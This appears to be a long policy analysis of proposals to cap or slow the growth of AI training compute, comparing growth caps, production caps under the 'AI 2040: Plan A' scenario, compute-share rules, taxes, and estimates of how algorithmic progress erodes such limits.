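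Both arguments depend on what counts as hardware improvement. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers has doubled every nine months, or 0.4 OOM a year, because their owners installed more chips as well as better ones. A cap of 0.2 OOM a year would let training compute grow faster than the performance of a single chip but only half as fast as the leading supercomputers. Owners would accumulate capacity that they could not lawfully use in a single run, which would become dangerous if the limit ended. The rate of chip improvement could also change, especially if AI systems start to design the chips. Drafters could tie the cap to measured hardware progress instead of fixing it at 0.2 OOM, but then governments and companies would argue every year about the measurement.

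A regulator could also base the rate on how long it takes to test a model. Calero's essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* argues that capabilities should grow slowly enough for tests to catch dangerous ones as they emerge. If a full round of testing takes six months, a limit that grows by 0.2 OOM a year rises by 26% during the round. At the recent rate of 0.7 OOM a year, the largest training run more than doubles in that time. Nobody knows how large an increase is safe, so a regulator using this approach would have to state an assumption about that to arrive at a rate.

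| Growth cap (OOM a year) | Growth a year | Doubling time | Limit after 5 years, starting at 5×10^26 FLOP | Time to grow a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26% | 3 years | 1.6×10^27 | 20 years |
| 0.2 | 58% | 18 months | 5.0×10^27 | 10 years |
| 0.3 | 100% | 1 year | 1.6×10^28 | 6.7 years |
| 0.4 | 150% | 9 months | 5.0×10^28 | 5 years |
| 0.7 (recent trend) | 400% | 5 months | 1.6×10^30 | 2.9 years |

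### One path for everyone or a cap on each developer

Nardo's limit in any given year is the same number of FLOP for every developer. A government could instead limit how much each developer can grow beyond its own largest run. Even if both limits allowed the same growth rate, they would affect competition very differently.

In this example, the leader's largest training run is 5×10^26 FLOP, the follower's is 5×10^25, and the cap is 0.2 OOM a year. The common path starts at the leader's level. Because the follower is far below that path, it can grow as fast as its money and chips allow, which is assumed in the table to be fivefold a year.

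| Years after the start | Leader, either rule (FLOP) | Follower, common path (FLOP) | Follower, individual cap (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0×10^26 | 5.0×10^25 | 5.0×10^25 |
| 1 | 7.9×10^26 | 2.5×10^26 | 7.9×10^25 |
| 2 | 1.3×10^27 | 1.3×10^27 | 1.3×10^26 |
| 3 | 2.0×10^27 | 2.0×10^27 | 2.0×10^26 |

On the common path, the follower catches up in two years, because it starts one order of magnitude behind the leader and gains half an order of magnitude a year. If it could afford to increase its training compute only 2.5-fold a year, it would need five years. Under individual caps, both developers increase their training compute by 58% a year, so the leader stays ten times ahead for as long as the rule lasts.

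People disagree about whether it is good for followers to catch up. Calero notes that a cap of the same size for every company restricts only the leaders and lets more followers catch up with them, which makes some risks worse. More companies could then build the most dangerous permitted model, and more would have to protect it from theft. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes the opposite view in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He wants other companies and countries to reach the frontier because he fears what a few executives or one president could do with a monopoly on advanced AI. Worry about theft and misuse is therefore a reason to prefer individual caps, while worry about concentrated power is a reason to prefer the common path.

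Individual caps have practical problems whichever fear is greater. A new company has no previous run to grow from, so the rule needs a minimum amount of compute that anyone may use. The rule also has to limit growth per year rather than per run. If each run could be 58% larger than the last, a developer that trained a model every month could grow about 250-fold in a year. And the regulator has to know each company's past compute accurately. If the cap allows growth of 0.2 OOM (58%) a year, an error of a factor of 2.2, the average for Epoch AI's estimates from test scores, equals 20 months of permitted growth.

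In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose tradable permits for AI computation, mainly to make AI more efficient and reduce its energy use. They describe grandfathering, a method from emissions trading in which a company's allowance is its historical emissions multiplied by a factor below one. An individual growth cap applies the same rule to training compute, with a factor of 1.58. In emissions trading, they report, grandfathering reduces pollution but gives companies less reason to invest in efficient technology, and policymakers tend not to prefer it. A developer that expected individual caps would also hurry to complete the biggest run it could before they took effect, because a bigger past run would give it a bigger allowance. Under a backdated common path, it would gain nothing by hurrying.

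### Plan A's cap on production

Nardo's target limits the compute in one model, while other proposals limit how much computing hardware a country may add. The most detailed of these is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

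According to Rodriguez and Cox, the agreement has four principles. Governments gain time by preventing AI systems from rapidly improving their own successors. Companies publish their AI research, though not their customers' conversations. Access to AI spreads widely, so that no company or country is far ahead of the rest. Finally, the parties can reverse the build-up of hardware by destroying new data centers if the agreement collapses. Each country regulates its own companies, and the others can check that it does. The plan assumes this is feasible because about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centers that governments could declare to each other. In the mid-2030s, when AI outperforms top human experts at almost everything, the parties stop further increases in its capabilities until they have better ways to control it.

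The group gives something like Plan A only a 5 to 20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo estimates that even if the plan happens, the risk of total catastrophe is about 15%. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that he sees the plan partly as a minimum standard that politicians' other ideas about AI ought to beat.

Under Plan A, participating countries limit growth in the total production of compute and robots to fourfold a year. Rodriguez and Cox mention a cap of one doubling a year, but that figure probably refers to the economy as a whole, since it appears in a sentence about economic growth, which the scenario puts at about 85% a year by 2032–33.

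Fourfold growth is 0.6 OOM a year, three times Nardo's rate. A cap at that level would not restrict today's chip industry, since the computing power sold grows only about 2.5-fold a year. Robot production is even further below the limit. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that output doubles on average about every three years, and that a shortage of high-precision gears called reducers currently limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year. The cap is meant for a later economy in which AI systems and robots build the factories that make more of them.

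By 2032 the American cap in the scenario is 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion H100s. The chip figure is about 250 times the number of advanced AI chips that Epoch AI estimates exist worldwide today, before adjusting for differences in speed. If 100,000 H100s can perform 10^27 FLOP in 117 days, 5 billion could perform 5×10^31 in the same time, or 100,000 times the compute of Grok 4. A production cap of this size does almost nothing to limit a training run, so Plan A depends on monitoring inside data centers to control what the chips do. It also allows so much compute to accumulate that a collapse of the agreement would be very dangerous.

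The cap on production controls how fast machines spread through the economy, and it makes permits for new compute and robots valuable. Governments auction these permits, which buyers may trade freely, and pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend. A bidder will offer up to the profit it expects from one more machine after the costs of building and running it. In the scenario, a robot permit costs around $200,000 in 2032. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) include state-issued permits for compute and robots in their survey of policies for sharing the gains from automation, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. They expect most income in a fully automated economy to go to the owners of compute and robots, so only policies that reach this income would reduce inequality. An auction reaches it because the permit price takes part of the machine's profit.

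Most existing emissions trading schemes give allowances away at the start instead of auctioning them. Bornstein and Bedi explain that the European Union, China, California and South Korea do this so that companies don't move to places with looser rules. Plan A's negotiators could worry less about companies relocating if every country with a major AI programme joined. If a few stayed out, the negotiators would face the same problem that led carbon regulators to give allowances away.

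Trading also suits compute less well than it suits carbon. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, but as Calero notes, a FLOP that a leading developer uses for frontier research is not equivalent to one that a startup uses. An auction would give permits to the companies willing to pay most for them, and those may be the companies whose work carries the greatest risk.

Countries would face the choice between common and individual limits again when dividing the total. China makes far more robots than the United States, so caps based on existing numbers would preserve its lead, and the United States would object. A per-person limit would still give China a larger total because it has more people, but its advantage would be smaller than it is now. It isn't obvious that the countries would agree on either formula, and they would also have to define what counts as a robot.

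A cap also requires deciding what counts as AI compute. Plan A leaves consumer hardware alone at first. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, this exemption could become unsafe if economic growth led factories to make far more consumer chips, because somebody could then gather a large stock of them without attracting attention. If production seemed likely to reach about twice today's level, Plan A's drafters suggest extending cap-and-trade to consumer chips, redesigning the chips so that nobody can use them to train AI, or both.

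### Minimum shares for customers and safety

Plan A requires an international agreement. In August 2026, after more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking for tools to pace AI development, AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of ideas that the United States could adopt alone. It offered them as tentative, after less than a week's work. One idea would require a company to use at least 70% of its compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Kokotajlo has suggested a looser split, with 80% for customers and 20% for all research and development.

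Requiring companies to use a minimum share of their compute to serve customers lets them keep earning money while they slow down. If the minimum were 100%, frontier training would stop. The group would also forbid companies to buy data generated by other companies' AI or to train on what their customers do, since either practice would turn compute reserved for customers into a source of research. Auditors with as much access as a senior employee would check how companies used their compute.

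The safety minimum is harder to enforce, because much research improves both safety and capability, and an outsider can't easily tell the two apart. AI Futures Project would avoid having to distinguish them by requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code of everything they do with this 25%. A company that used it for capability research would then be funding work that also helped its competitors. But researchers might avoid testing safety methods on the company's best models, for fear of revealing how those models work. The group would therefore start at about 5%, allow auditors to approve exceptions, and raise the share once the system worked.

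These are percentages, so the amount of research compute still grows whenever the company buys more chips. If s is the permitted share and F the company's total compute at the start, and the total grows by a factor of f a year, research compute after t years is

R = s × F × f^t

If s is constant, research compute grows as fast as the fleet. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected in April 2025 that a leading company would come to use about a fifth of its compute for outside customers, leaving 80% for research, training and other internal work. Suppose a company starts with that split and 100 units of compute, and its fleet grows 2.5-fold a year, the pace at which the leading AI supercomputers have grown.

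| Years after the rule starts | Total compute | Research at 5% | Research at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5 | 20 |
| 1 | 250 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 2 | 625 | 31 | 125 |
| 3 | 1,563 | 78 | 313 |

The 5% rule cuts research compute from 80 units to 5 on the first day. Three years later the company has 78 units for research, almost as much as before the rule. Under the 20% rule, research compute passes its old level after about 18 months. Without any rule, the company would have had 1,250 units for research by the third year, so the restriction is still severe compared with unrestricted growth. But it is not a ceiling, and it would allow training runs as large as today's. A company with a million H100s could use its 5% for one run and match the training compute of Grok 4 in about four months.

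The rule makes research growth expensive when customers are scarce. To add one chip for its own capability research, a company at the 5% limit must buy 20 and find outside users for 14 of them. Strong demand would make this easy. In a weak market, the company could cut its prices until enough people used the chips, so the rule's effect would depend partly on how much money investors were willing to lose.

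To turn a share rule into a growth cap, the government would have to lower the permitted share each year. If the fleet grows 2.5-fold a year and the target is 0.2 OOM a year, the share has to fall by 37% annually, from 5% to 3.2%, then to 2% and then to 1.3%. AI Futures Project wants the government to adjust the minimums in response to measured capabilities rather than on a timetable. The group also accepts that a constant share would gain most of the extra time while AI is still relatively weak. It thinks time is most valuable later, when the systems are more dangerous and can also do more of the safety research. A growing fleet is one plausible cause of the early gain, since the cut in research compute is deepest on the first day and shrinks as the fleet grows.

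### A minimum age for models used in research

As an alternative to minimum shares, the group proposes letting companies use a model to help with AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. Companies could still train new models of any size and sell them immediately.

The rule would prevent a company from using a model for AI research until the model was nine months old. When training compute grows fivefold a year, a frontier model has had about 3.3 times as much of it as a model from nine months earlier. If progress accelerates, the same nine months will mean a wider gap in capability. The rule would therefore have little effect if AI contributes only modestly to research, and a large effect if AI systems begin to design much better successors every few months. AI Futures Project considers this an advantage in persuading sceptics, because people who don't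 expect such a feedback loop should also expect the rule to be only a small burden. The public would get to use each new model months before the company could use it for research, which would give people outside the industry time to react. The delay would also make it harder for a misaligned model to influence the training of the next one.

Auditors would have to decide when a model is assisting with AI research, which is difficult when models are used for ordinary programming. An engineer who asks a new model to fix a bug in a data-processing script might be doing AI research, depending on what the data is for. Exceptions for testing and safety work would be sensible, but companies could claim that disputed uses fall under them. The group would drop the exceptions if they proved too easy to exploit.

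### A cap and a tax on research compute

Calero would set an absolute cap on the compute each company may use for research and development in a year. Final training runs take only about a tenth of that compute, and most improvements in methods come from the rest. The cap could rise over time at a rate the government adjusts. Unlike a rule reserving a minimum share of compute for customers, it would not loosen automatically when a company bought more chips.

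A separate limit on individual training runs would support the cap. Suppose a company normally uses 5×10^27 FLOP a year for research, including a tenth of that, 5×10^26 FLOP, for its largest model. If only the annual total were capped, the company could cancel its experiments and train one model with ten times as much compute. A limit on single runs prevents this, and an auditor can also recognise a huge training run more easily than thousands of small experiments.

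Below the cap, companies would pay a progressive tax, with a higher rate on each further block of compute and none on small users. Suppose, for illustration, that the cap is 5×10^27 FLOP a year. The first 10^27 is untaxed, the next 2×10^27 is taxed at 20% of its cost, and anything above that is taxed at 100%. At the Grok 4 run's cost per FLOP, a company that used 4×10^27 FLOP would spend about $3.9 billion on compute and pay about $1.4 billion in tax, or 35% of its compute spending. One that used 3×10^27 would pay 13%. Companies would still do their most valuable research but would drop projects that were barely worth their cost before tax.

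Calero uses the cap and the tax for different kinds of harm. If harm jumps suddenly once compute passes some level, as it might with an AI system that escapes human control, a government needs to be certain about the quantity of compute and should use a cap. If harm rises gradually, as with disruption that society needs time to absorb, a tax is better because it raises costs without forbidding any project. With a tax alone, the slowdown would fade as AI became more profitable and companies became willing to pay more. The cap keeps the slowdown from fading past a known point, but it prevents sudden harm only if the drafters have set it below the dangerous level, which nobody can yet locate.

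Enforcement depends on how companies label their compute. A regulator could estimate research use by subtracting the compute spent on customers from all the compute a company owns, then compare the result with the company's internal records. A dishonest company could still report experiments as compute spent on customers. It could also split in two and claim a full research allowance for each half, so Calero proposes that regulators add up the compute of related firms. Splitting would not help a company avoid Nardo's limit, which applies to each model, because both new companies would face the same maximum as before.

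## How algorithmic progress erodes both kinds of limit

A limit on training compute does not limit effective compute, which also rises as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of a each year, the largest effective compute that any model can have after t years is

C_0·(g·a)^t

where C_0 is the starting limit, g is the factor by which it changes each year, and efficiency is 1 at the start. Under a fixed ceiling, effective compute therefore grows by a factor of a every year. It would stay level only if g were 1/a, which is what a ratchet tries to achieve.

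### Four years under each rule

The table compares a = 3, which is close to the historical estimate, with a = 6, a more recent estimate. It assumes that every developer starts at the limit and that the limit does not affect the pace of research.

| Rule | Training compute after 4 years | Effective compute, a = 3 | Effective compute, a = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling | unchanged | 81x (1.9 OOM) | 1,300x (3.1 OOM) |
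| Growth cap of 0.2 OOM a year | 6.3x | 510x (2.7 OOM) | 8,200x (3.9 OOM) |
| No limit, fivefold growth | 625x | 50,000x (4.7 OOM) | 810,000x (5.9 OOM) |

Without a limit, training compute grows by 2.8 OOM in four years. The fixed ceiling removes all of that growth, and the growth cap removes 2.0 OOM. These amounts don't depend on a, but they are a smaller share of the growth in effective compute when algorithms improve faster. When a is 3, the ceiling removes 59% of that growth and the cap removes 42%. When a is 6, the shares fall to 47% and 34%.

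The same figures can be expressed as delays. If a is 3, developers under the ceiling would need almost ten years to reach the effective compute that unrestricted developers reach in four, and developers under the growth cap would need about seven. If a is 6, developers under the ceiling would need seven and a half years and those under the growth cap would need six. Faster algorithmic progress therefore weakens both limits and narrows the gap between them.

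The fivefold baseline matches the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which calculates that the largest models could have about 3,000 times more training compute by 2030 if the trend continued. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a more cautious baseline, in which compute grows 3.75-fold a year (1.5 for better hardware times 2.5 for larger investment). It then multiplies by 3 for better algorithms and rounds the product down to tenfold growth in effective compute a year. With 3.75-fold growth in compute, a fixed ceiling would remove 2.3 OOM of that growth in four years instead of 2.8.

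### Estimates of algorithmic progress

The figure of 3 comes from the history of language models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, covers hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. The researchers related each model's error in predicting text to its size and its training data, then estimated how much less compute later developers needed to reach the same error. The compute needed halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year and about 22,000 over the whole period. The interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the annual factor could be anywhere from 1.8 to 6.3.

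Several later estimates are higher. In December 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues put many benchmarks on a single scale and estimated a rate of about 6, with a range from 1 to 50. This is the figure that *From AGI to ASI* reports. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a February 2026 estimate of 10 by Ho alone, for all of training, including post-training. The highest estimate, 16 to 60, was made in December 2025 by Scher, the lead author of the MIRI draft. It measures catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reproduce a capability that some model already has.

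Other estimates are close to the original figure or below it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derived a rate of 3.5 a year from the length of the tasks that models can complete, with an interval of roughly 2 to 37. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to rebuild the gain from 2012 to 2023 from individual innovations and could account for a factor of 3,360, or 2.1 a year.

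| Estimate | a | What it measures | Effective compute after 4 years under a fixed ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Sum of known innovations, 2012–2023 | 19x |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.8 | Error in predicting text, 2012–2023 | 64x |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 | Length of tasks completed | 150x |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6 | Benchmark scores | 1,300x |
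| Ho | 10 | All of training | 10,000x |
| Scher | 16 to 60 | Catch-up progress | 66,000x to 13 million x |

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ partly because they cover different stages of training. Error in predicting text reflects only pre-training, while benchmark scores and the length of tasks a model can complete also reflect post-training, which has improved quickly. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. A study that includes this move will find faster progress than one that leaves it out.

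Poor data is another cause. Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they calculate how much extra compute should have raised capability and attribute the rest of the gain to better algorithms. Any error in the compute estimate becomes an error in a, and Cunningham and colleagues consider the compute estimates for models since 2024 uncertain. Suppose a researcher compares two models released a year apart and misjudges the compute of one by a factor of 2.2, the average error when Epoch AI infers compute from test scores. A true rate of 3 could then appear as 1.4 or 6.6.

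Developers also differ in efficiency at any one time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that shared improvements raised efficiency 7.5-fold over a period in which frontier compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. But some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. Anyone who compares an inefficient developer's early model with an efficient developer's later one will count part of the gap between developers as algorithmic progress.

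Catch-up progress should be faster than frontier progress, since a follower can copy published methods and train on a stronger model's answers. The catch-up rate is the relevant one under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, because developers would mostly be reproducing abilities that larger models already have. Under a limit at or above the frontier, the rate at which better methods produce new abilities matters more. The drafters who chose the lowest ceiling therefore face the highest estimates of a, which helps explain why they also want to restrict algorithmic research.

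### How much compute researchers need to find better methods

The four-year example treats a as independent of the limit. That could be wrong, because researchers need compute to develop and test new methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), MIRI researcher Barnett tried to measure how much they need. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he used the original paper to estimate the total FLOP of the experiments and the speed of the hardware. He then counted how many of the innovations researchers could still have developed under various caps.

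About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half under a limit of eight H100s. The transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, took about 4×10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight older chips. Nine of the innovations used negligible compute, since they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers can check them with a few training steps. But some of these nine needed many chips at once. For ZeRO, a way of dividing training between chips, the researchers used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

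Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The caps he considers are much stricter than most proposals, because they limit all the computing an organisation does in a given period or all the chips it owns. A ceiling on single training runs leaves smaller experiments unrestricted.

This may change as research requires more compute. Among innovations that took a significant amount of compute to develop, the amount needed grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median innovation of 2028 would need 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at that level could slow research. A cap on an organisation's total compute would have this effect sooner than a ceiling on single runs, because the 10^24 FLOP covers all the experiments in a paper, which may involve dozens of models.

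The study probably understates how much compute innovation takes. It leaves out failed experiments, post-training, most of the later work to confirm that a method still helps in large models, and everything that closed companies didn't publish. But researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments and abandon weak ideas sooner, so they could probably manage with less than the papers report.

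A more serious problem is that Barnett counts every innovation equally, whether it saves 20% of the compute or 98%. A cap that spared half the innovations could therefore remove much more or much less than half of the progress, depending on which half it spared.

### Methods that need scale

The transformer took little compute to develop, but its advantage over earlier designs grows with the size of the training run. Researchers measure such advantages by compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed for a given result. This gain is constant for some methods, but for others it rises with scale. If the old method needs C FLOP to reach a result, the new one needs C/f(C) FLOP, where f(C) is the gain and increases with C.

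Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small models, with up to 29 million parameters, using modern and early transformers as well as the transformer's main predecessor, the long short-term memory network (LSTM). Most of the changes made since 2017 gave about the same modest benefit at every scale. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from 8-fold to 29-fold in their experiments, and reaches 352-fold when extrapolated to typical 2023 compute budgets. Better balancing of model size against training data, which also helps more in larger runs, adds a factor of 3.7. Measured in orders of magnitude, these two changes account for 88% of the gain the researchers could reconstruct. In very small runs, all the innovations together reduce the compute needed by a factor of less than 100, compared with the factor of 22,000 that Ho and colleagues estimated.

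If this is right, much of what looks like steady invention is a few old inventions helping more as developers use more compute. The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger models that improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs and not at all relative to ordinary transformers. They infer that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, might slow algorithmic progress substantially. But their own training runs were tiny, so the large figures depend on an extrapolation that is sensitive to small errors. They also did not test better training data or post-training.

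Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* works out what this would mean for a limit, using figures that apparently come from an earlier version of the same study. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold between 2017 and 2025 instead of 21,400-fold. The compute needed for a given result would have halved every 13 months (an efficiency gain of 1.9 times a year) instead of every seven.

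A simple formula shows how this affects the four-year example. Let

a = a_0·g^b

where a_0 is the rate of progress when compute doesn't grow and b measures how strongly the gains depend on scale. If a_0 is 1.9 and b is 0.28, a is about 3 when compute grows fivefold a year, as in the first example, but it falls to about 2.2 under the growth cap and 1.9 under the ceiling.

| Rule | Effective compute after 4 years, a always 3 | With scale-dependent progress |
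|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling | 81x | 13x |
| Growth cap of 0.2 OOM a year | 510x | 140x |
| No limit, fivefold growth | 50,000x | 50,000x |

Both limits work better than before, and the ceiling improves more. It now removes about three-quarters of the growth in effective compute, up from 59%, while the growth cap removes 55%, up from 42%. The values of a_0 and b are only illustrative, but for any b above zero, a growth cap has two drawbacks. It allows extra compute, and it lets developers get more out of methods they already have.

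Forethought thinks a hard cap on training runs is more effective than earlier estimates implied, and that bans on algorithmic research are therefore less necessary. It is more doubtful about plans, such as *AI 2040: Plan A*, that let training compute grow while trying to hold algorithms back. With enough compute, even a badly built transformer is obviously better than an LSTM, so researchers need less skill to notice a good idea.

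### Whether small experiments are enough

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts major innovations into compute-dependent ones, whose benefits appear mainly in large runs, and compute-independent ones, which help at any scale. Among the compute-dependent innovations, it estimates from published results a gain of 20- to 50-fold for the transformer and 7- to 11-fold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. The compute-independent methods saved much less compute. Rotary position embeddings, which encode word order, and layer normalisation, which stabilises training, each gave a gain of about 1.7-fold.

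The researchers then trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters to check the classification.

| Method | Classified as | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52x | 0.96x |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary position embeddings | Independent | 1.87x | 1.35x |
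| Three independent methods together | Independent | 3.48x | 1.80x |

The first two methods made training less efficient in the smaller model and nearly broke even in the larger one. That fits the theory, but neither produced a gain, so the test doesn't show that they help at scale. The methods that should work equally well at every scale lost much of their advantage when the model doubled in size. The experiment used only two model sizes, both very small, so it supports the general distinction better than it supports any forecast for frontier models.

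Josephson, who worked on the study, estimates in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99% of past gains. He expects limits on hardware to slow progress without halting it. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI timelines, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though frontier-scale runs have become rarer. Josephson replies that experiments at leading companies are small only compared with the final run. He says they may use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is enough to reveal many methods that work well at scale.

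This reply weakens the case that a ceiling on single runs would stop discovery. A hundred H100s take about four months to perform 10^24 FLOP, so even the MIRI ceiling would allow most experiments of that kind, subject to its inspections. Researchers could often identify a method that helps at scale and measure how its benefit grows. The ceiling would mainly stop them from using the method in a larger model, and they could keep it to use once the limit ended.

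Researchers might also look for different methods. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme model in which capability equals min(A, T)·T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until compute grows, so a fixed ceiling would eventually stop progress. But they also suggest another explanation for the historical pattern, that companies may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected to have more compute every year. Under a lasting limit, companies would have a reason to search for methods that make better use of small runs, as universities do now. Barnett expects a similar shift.

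The *Secret Sauce* study gives some support to that expectation. It attributes most progress at the frontier to compute but finds that technical progress has its largest effects below the frontier. This seems to conflict with the slow progress that Gundlach and colleagues measured at small scale. Part of the explanation may be that their experiments did not cover better data or training on the outputs of larger models, both of which can help a small model a great deal.

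There is even less evidence for post-training. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers probably works better in larger models, because a model has to solve some problems before a developer can reward its successes. Nobody has measured how that benefit changes with compute as cleanly as researchers have for pre-training. Post-training has produced much of the recent improvement, so this is a large gap in the case that a ceiling would slow algorithmic progress.

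### Task length when compute slows

Whitfill and colleagues take a different approach and model the effect of slower compute growth on what AI systems can do. They use the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation nonprofit METR. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would take, that it completes half the time. Between 2019 and 2025 this horizon doubled about every seven months. Two equations describe the process:

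Y = F(A·C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

Y is the time horizon, A algorithmic efficiency, C training compute and E the compute for experiments. A positive β means that improvements get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. When E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. The growth rate of the horizon is then

γ × (growth of C + (λ/β) × growth of E)

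where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If C and E both grow half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast.

The model requires γ to be constant. To test this, the researchers compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because each family uses nearly the same algorithms throughout. They measured the horizons of the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred other horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after a correction for how well each developer had balanced model size and data. They estimated γ at about 0.45, so ten times the effective compute gives a horizon about 2.8 times as long.

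Under OpenAI's projections of its own spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the model predicts a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the remaining progress falls in the period of slow growth.

The paper considers a slowdown in all research compute, but its equation can also be applied to a limit on single runs. It quotes an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With that value, if C and E would otherwise both grow by 0.7 OOM a year, stopping the growth of C removes about half of the growth in the horizon. Capping the growth of C at 0.2 OOM a year removes 37%. The remaining growth continues because compute for experiments keeps growing. If a rule also froze that compute, as a fixed version of Calero's cap on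 research would, algorithmic progress would gradually slow toward zero in this model.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The test covers only two families, and the curve flattens somewhat among the largest models. Allowing for this flattening increased the delay to a one-week horizon from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model made less difference, with halved compute growth cutting horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. The model also assumes that the horizon has grown at a constant rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports doubling times of four to seven months from newer METR data. If horizon growth has sped up without faster compute growth, the two are not simply proportional.

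### If AI systems speed up the research

Whitfill and colleagues treat experimental compute as the only input to research, which excludes a feedback loop in which AI systems do more of the research and so improve their successors faster. Under a fixed ceiling, such a loop would make algorithmic progress speed up from year to year. Tadepalli models the loop with computing hardware and human labour held constant. In this model, progress accelerates only if AI can take over research tasks quickly enough and the amount of research each unit of compute yields grows fast enough. The second condition requires every doubling of research effort to more than double the work that the same chips can do. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling multiplies that work by slightly more than two, with a wide margin of error.

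An acceleration occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. It never occurs in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurs in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The disagreement over a therefore affects the forecast twice, because a higher rate erodes a ceiling faster from the start and also makes an acceleration more likely. Tadepalli leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which could prevent the acceleration. A ceiling on single runs would create a shortage of compute for training but not for experiments.

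Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is still too weak to sustain itself. They calculate that each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%, and they roughly estimate that it has raised it by 9% since coding agents arrived. They also cite a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars. However, the 9% estimate has been rising, and it relies partly on engineers' reports of their own productivity.

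### Wider access below an unchanged limit

Better algorithms also change who can build a model with a given capability. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) distinguishes two effects. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance as its cost falls. The performance effect is that anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model. The paper measures efficiency per dollar, which combines better algorithms with cheaper hardware. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

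Neither a fixed ceiling nor a growth cap stops the access effect, because a developer who needs less compute every year moves further below the limit. The table shows estimates of what it would take to match Grok 4 four years after its training run, if the amount of compute a dollar buys doubles every two years. The last column uses the speed that the MIRI drafters assume for H100s.

| Algorithmic progress (a) | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost | H100s needed for a run of 117 days |
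|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6×10^24 | $1.5 million | 620 |
| 6 | 4×10^23 | $95,000 | 39 |
| 16 | 8×10^21 | $1,900 | 1 |

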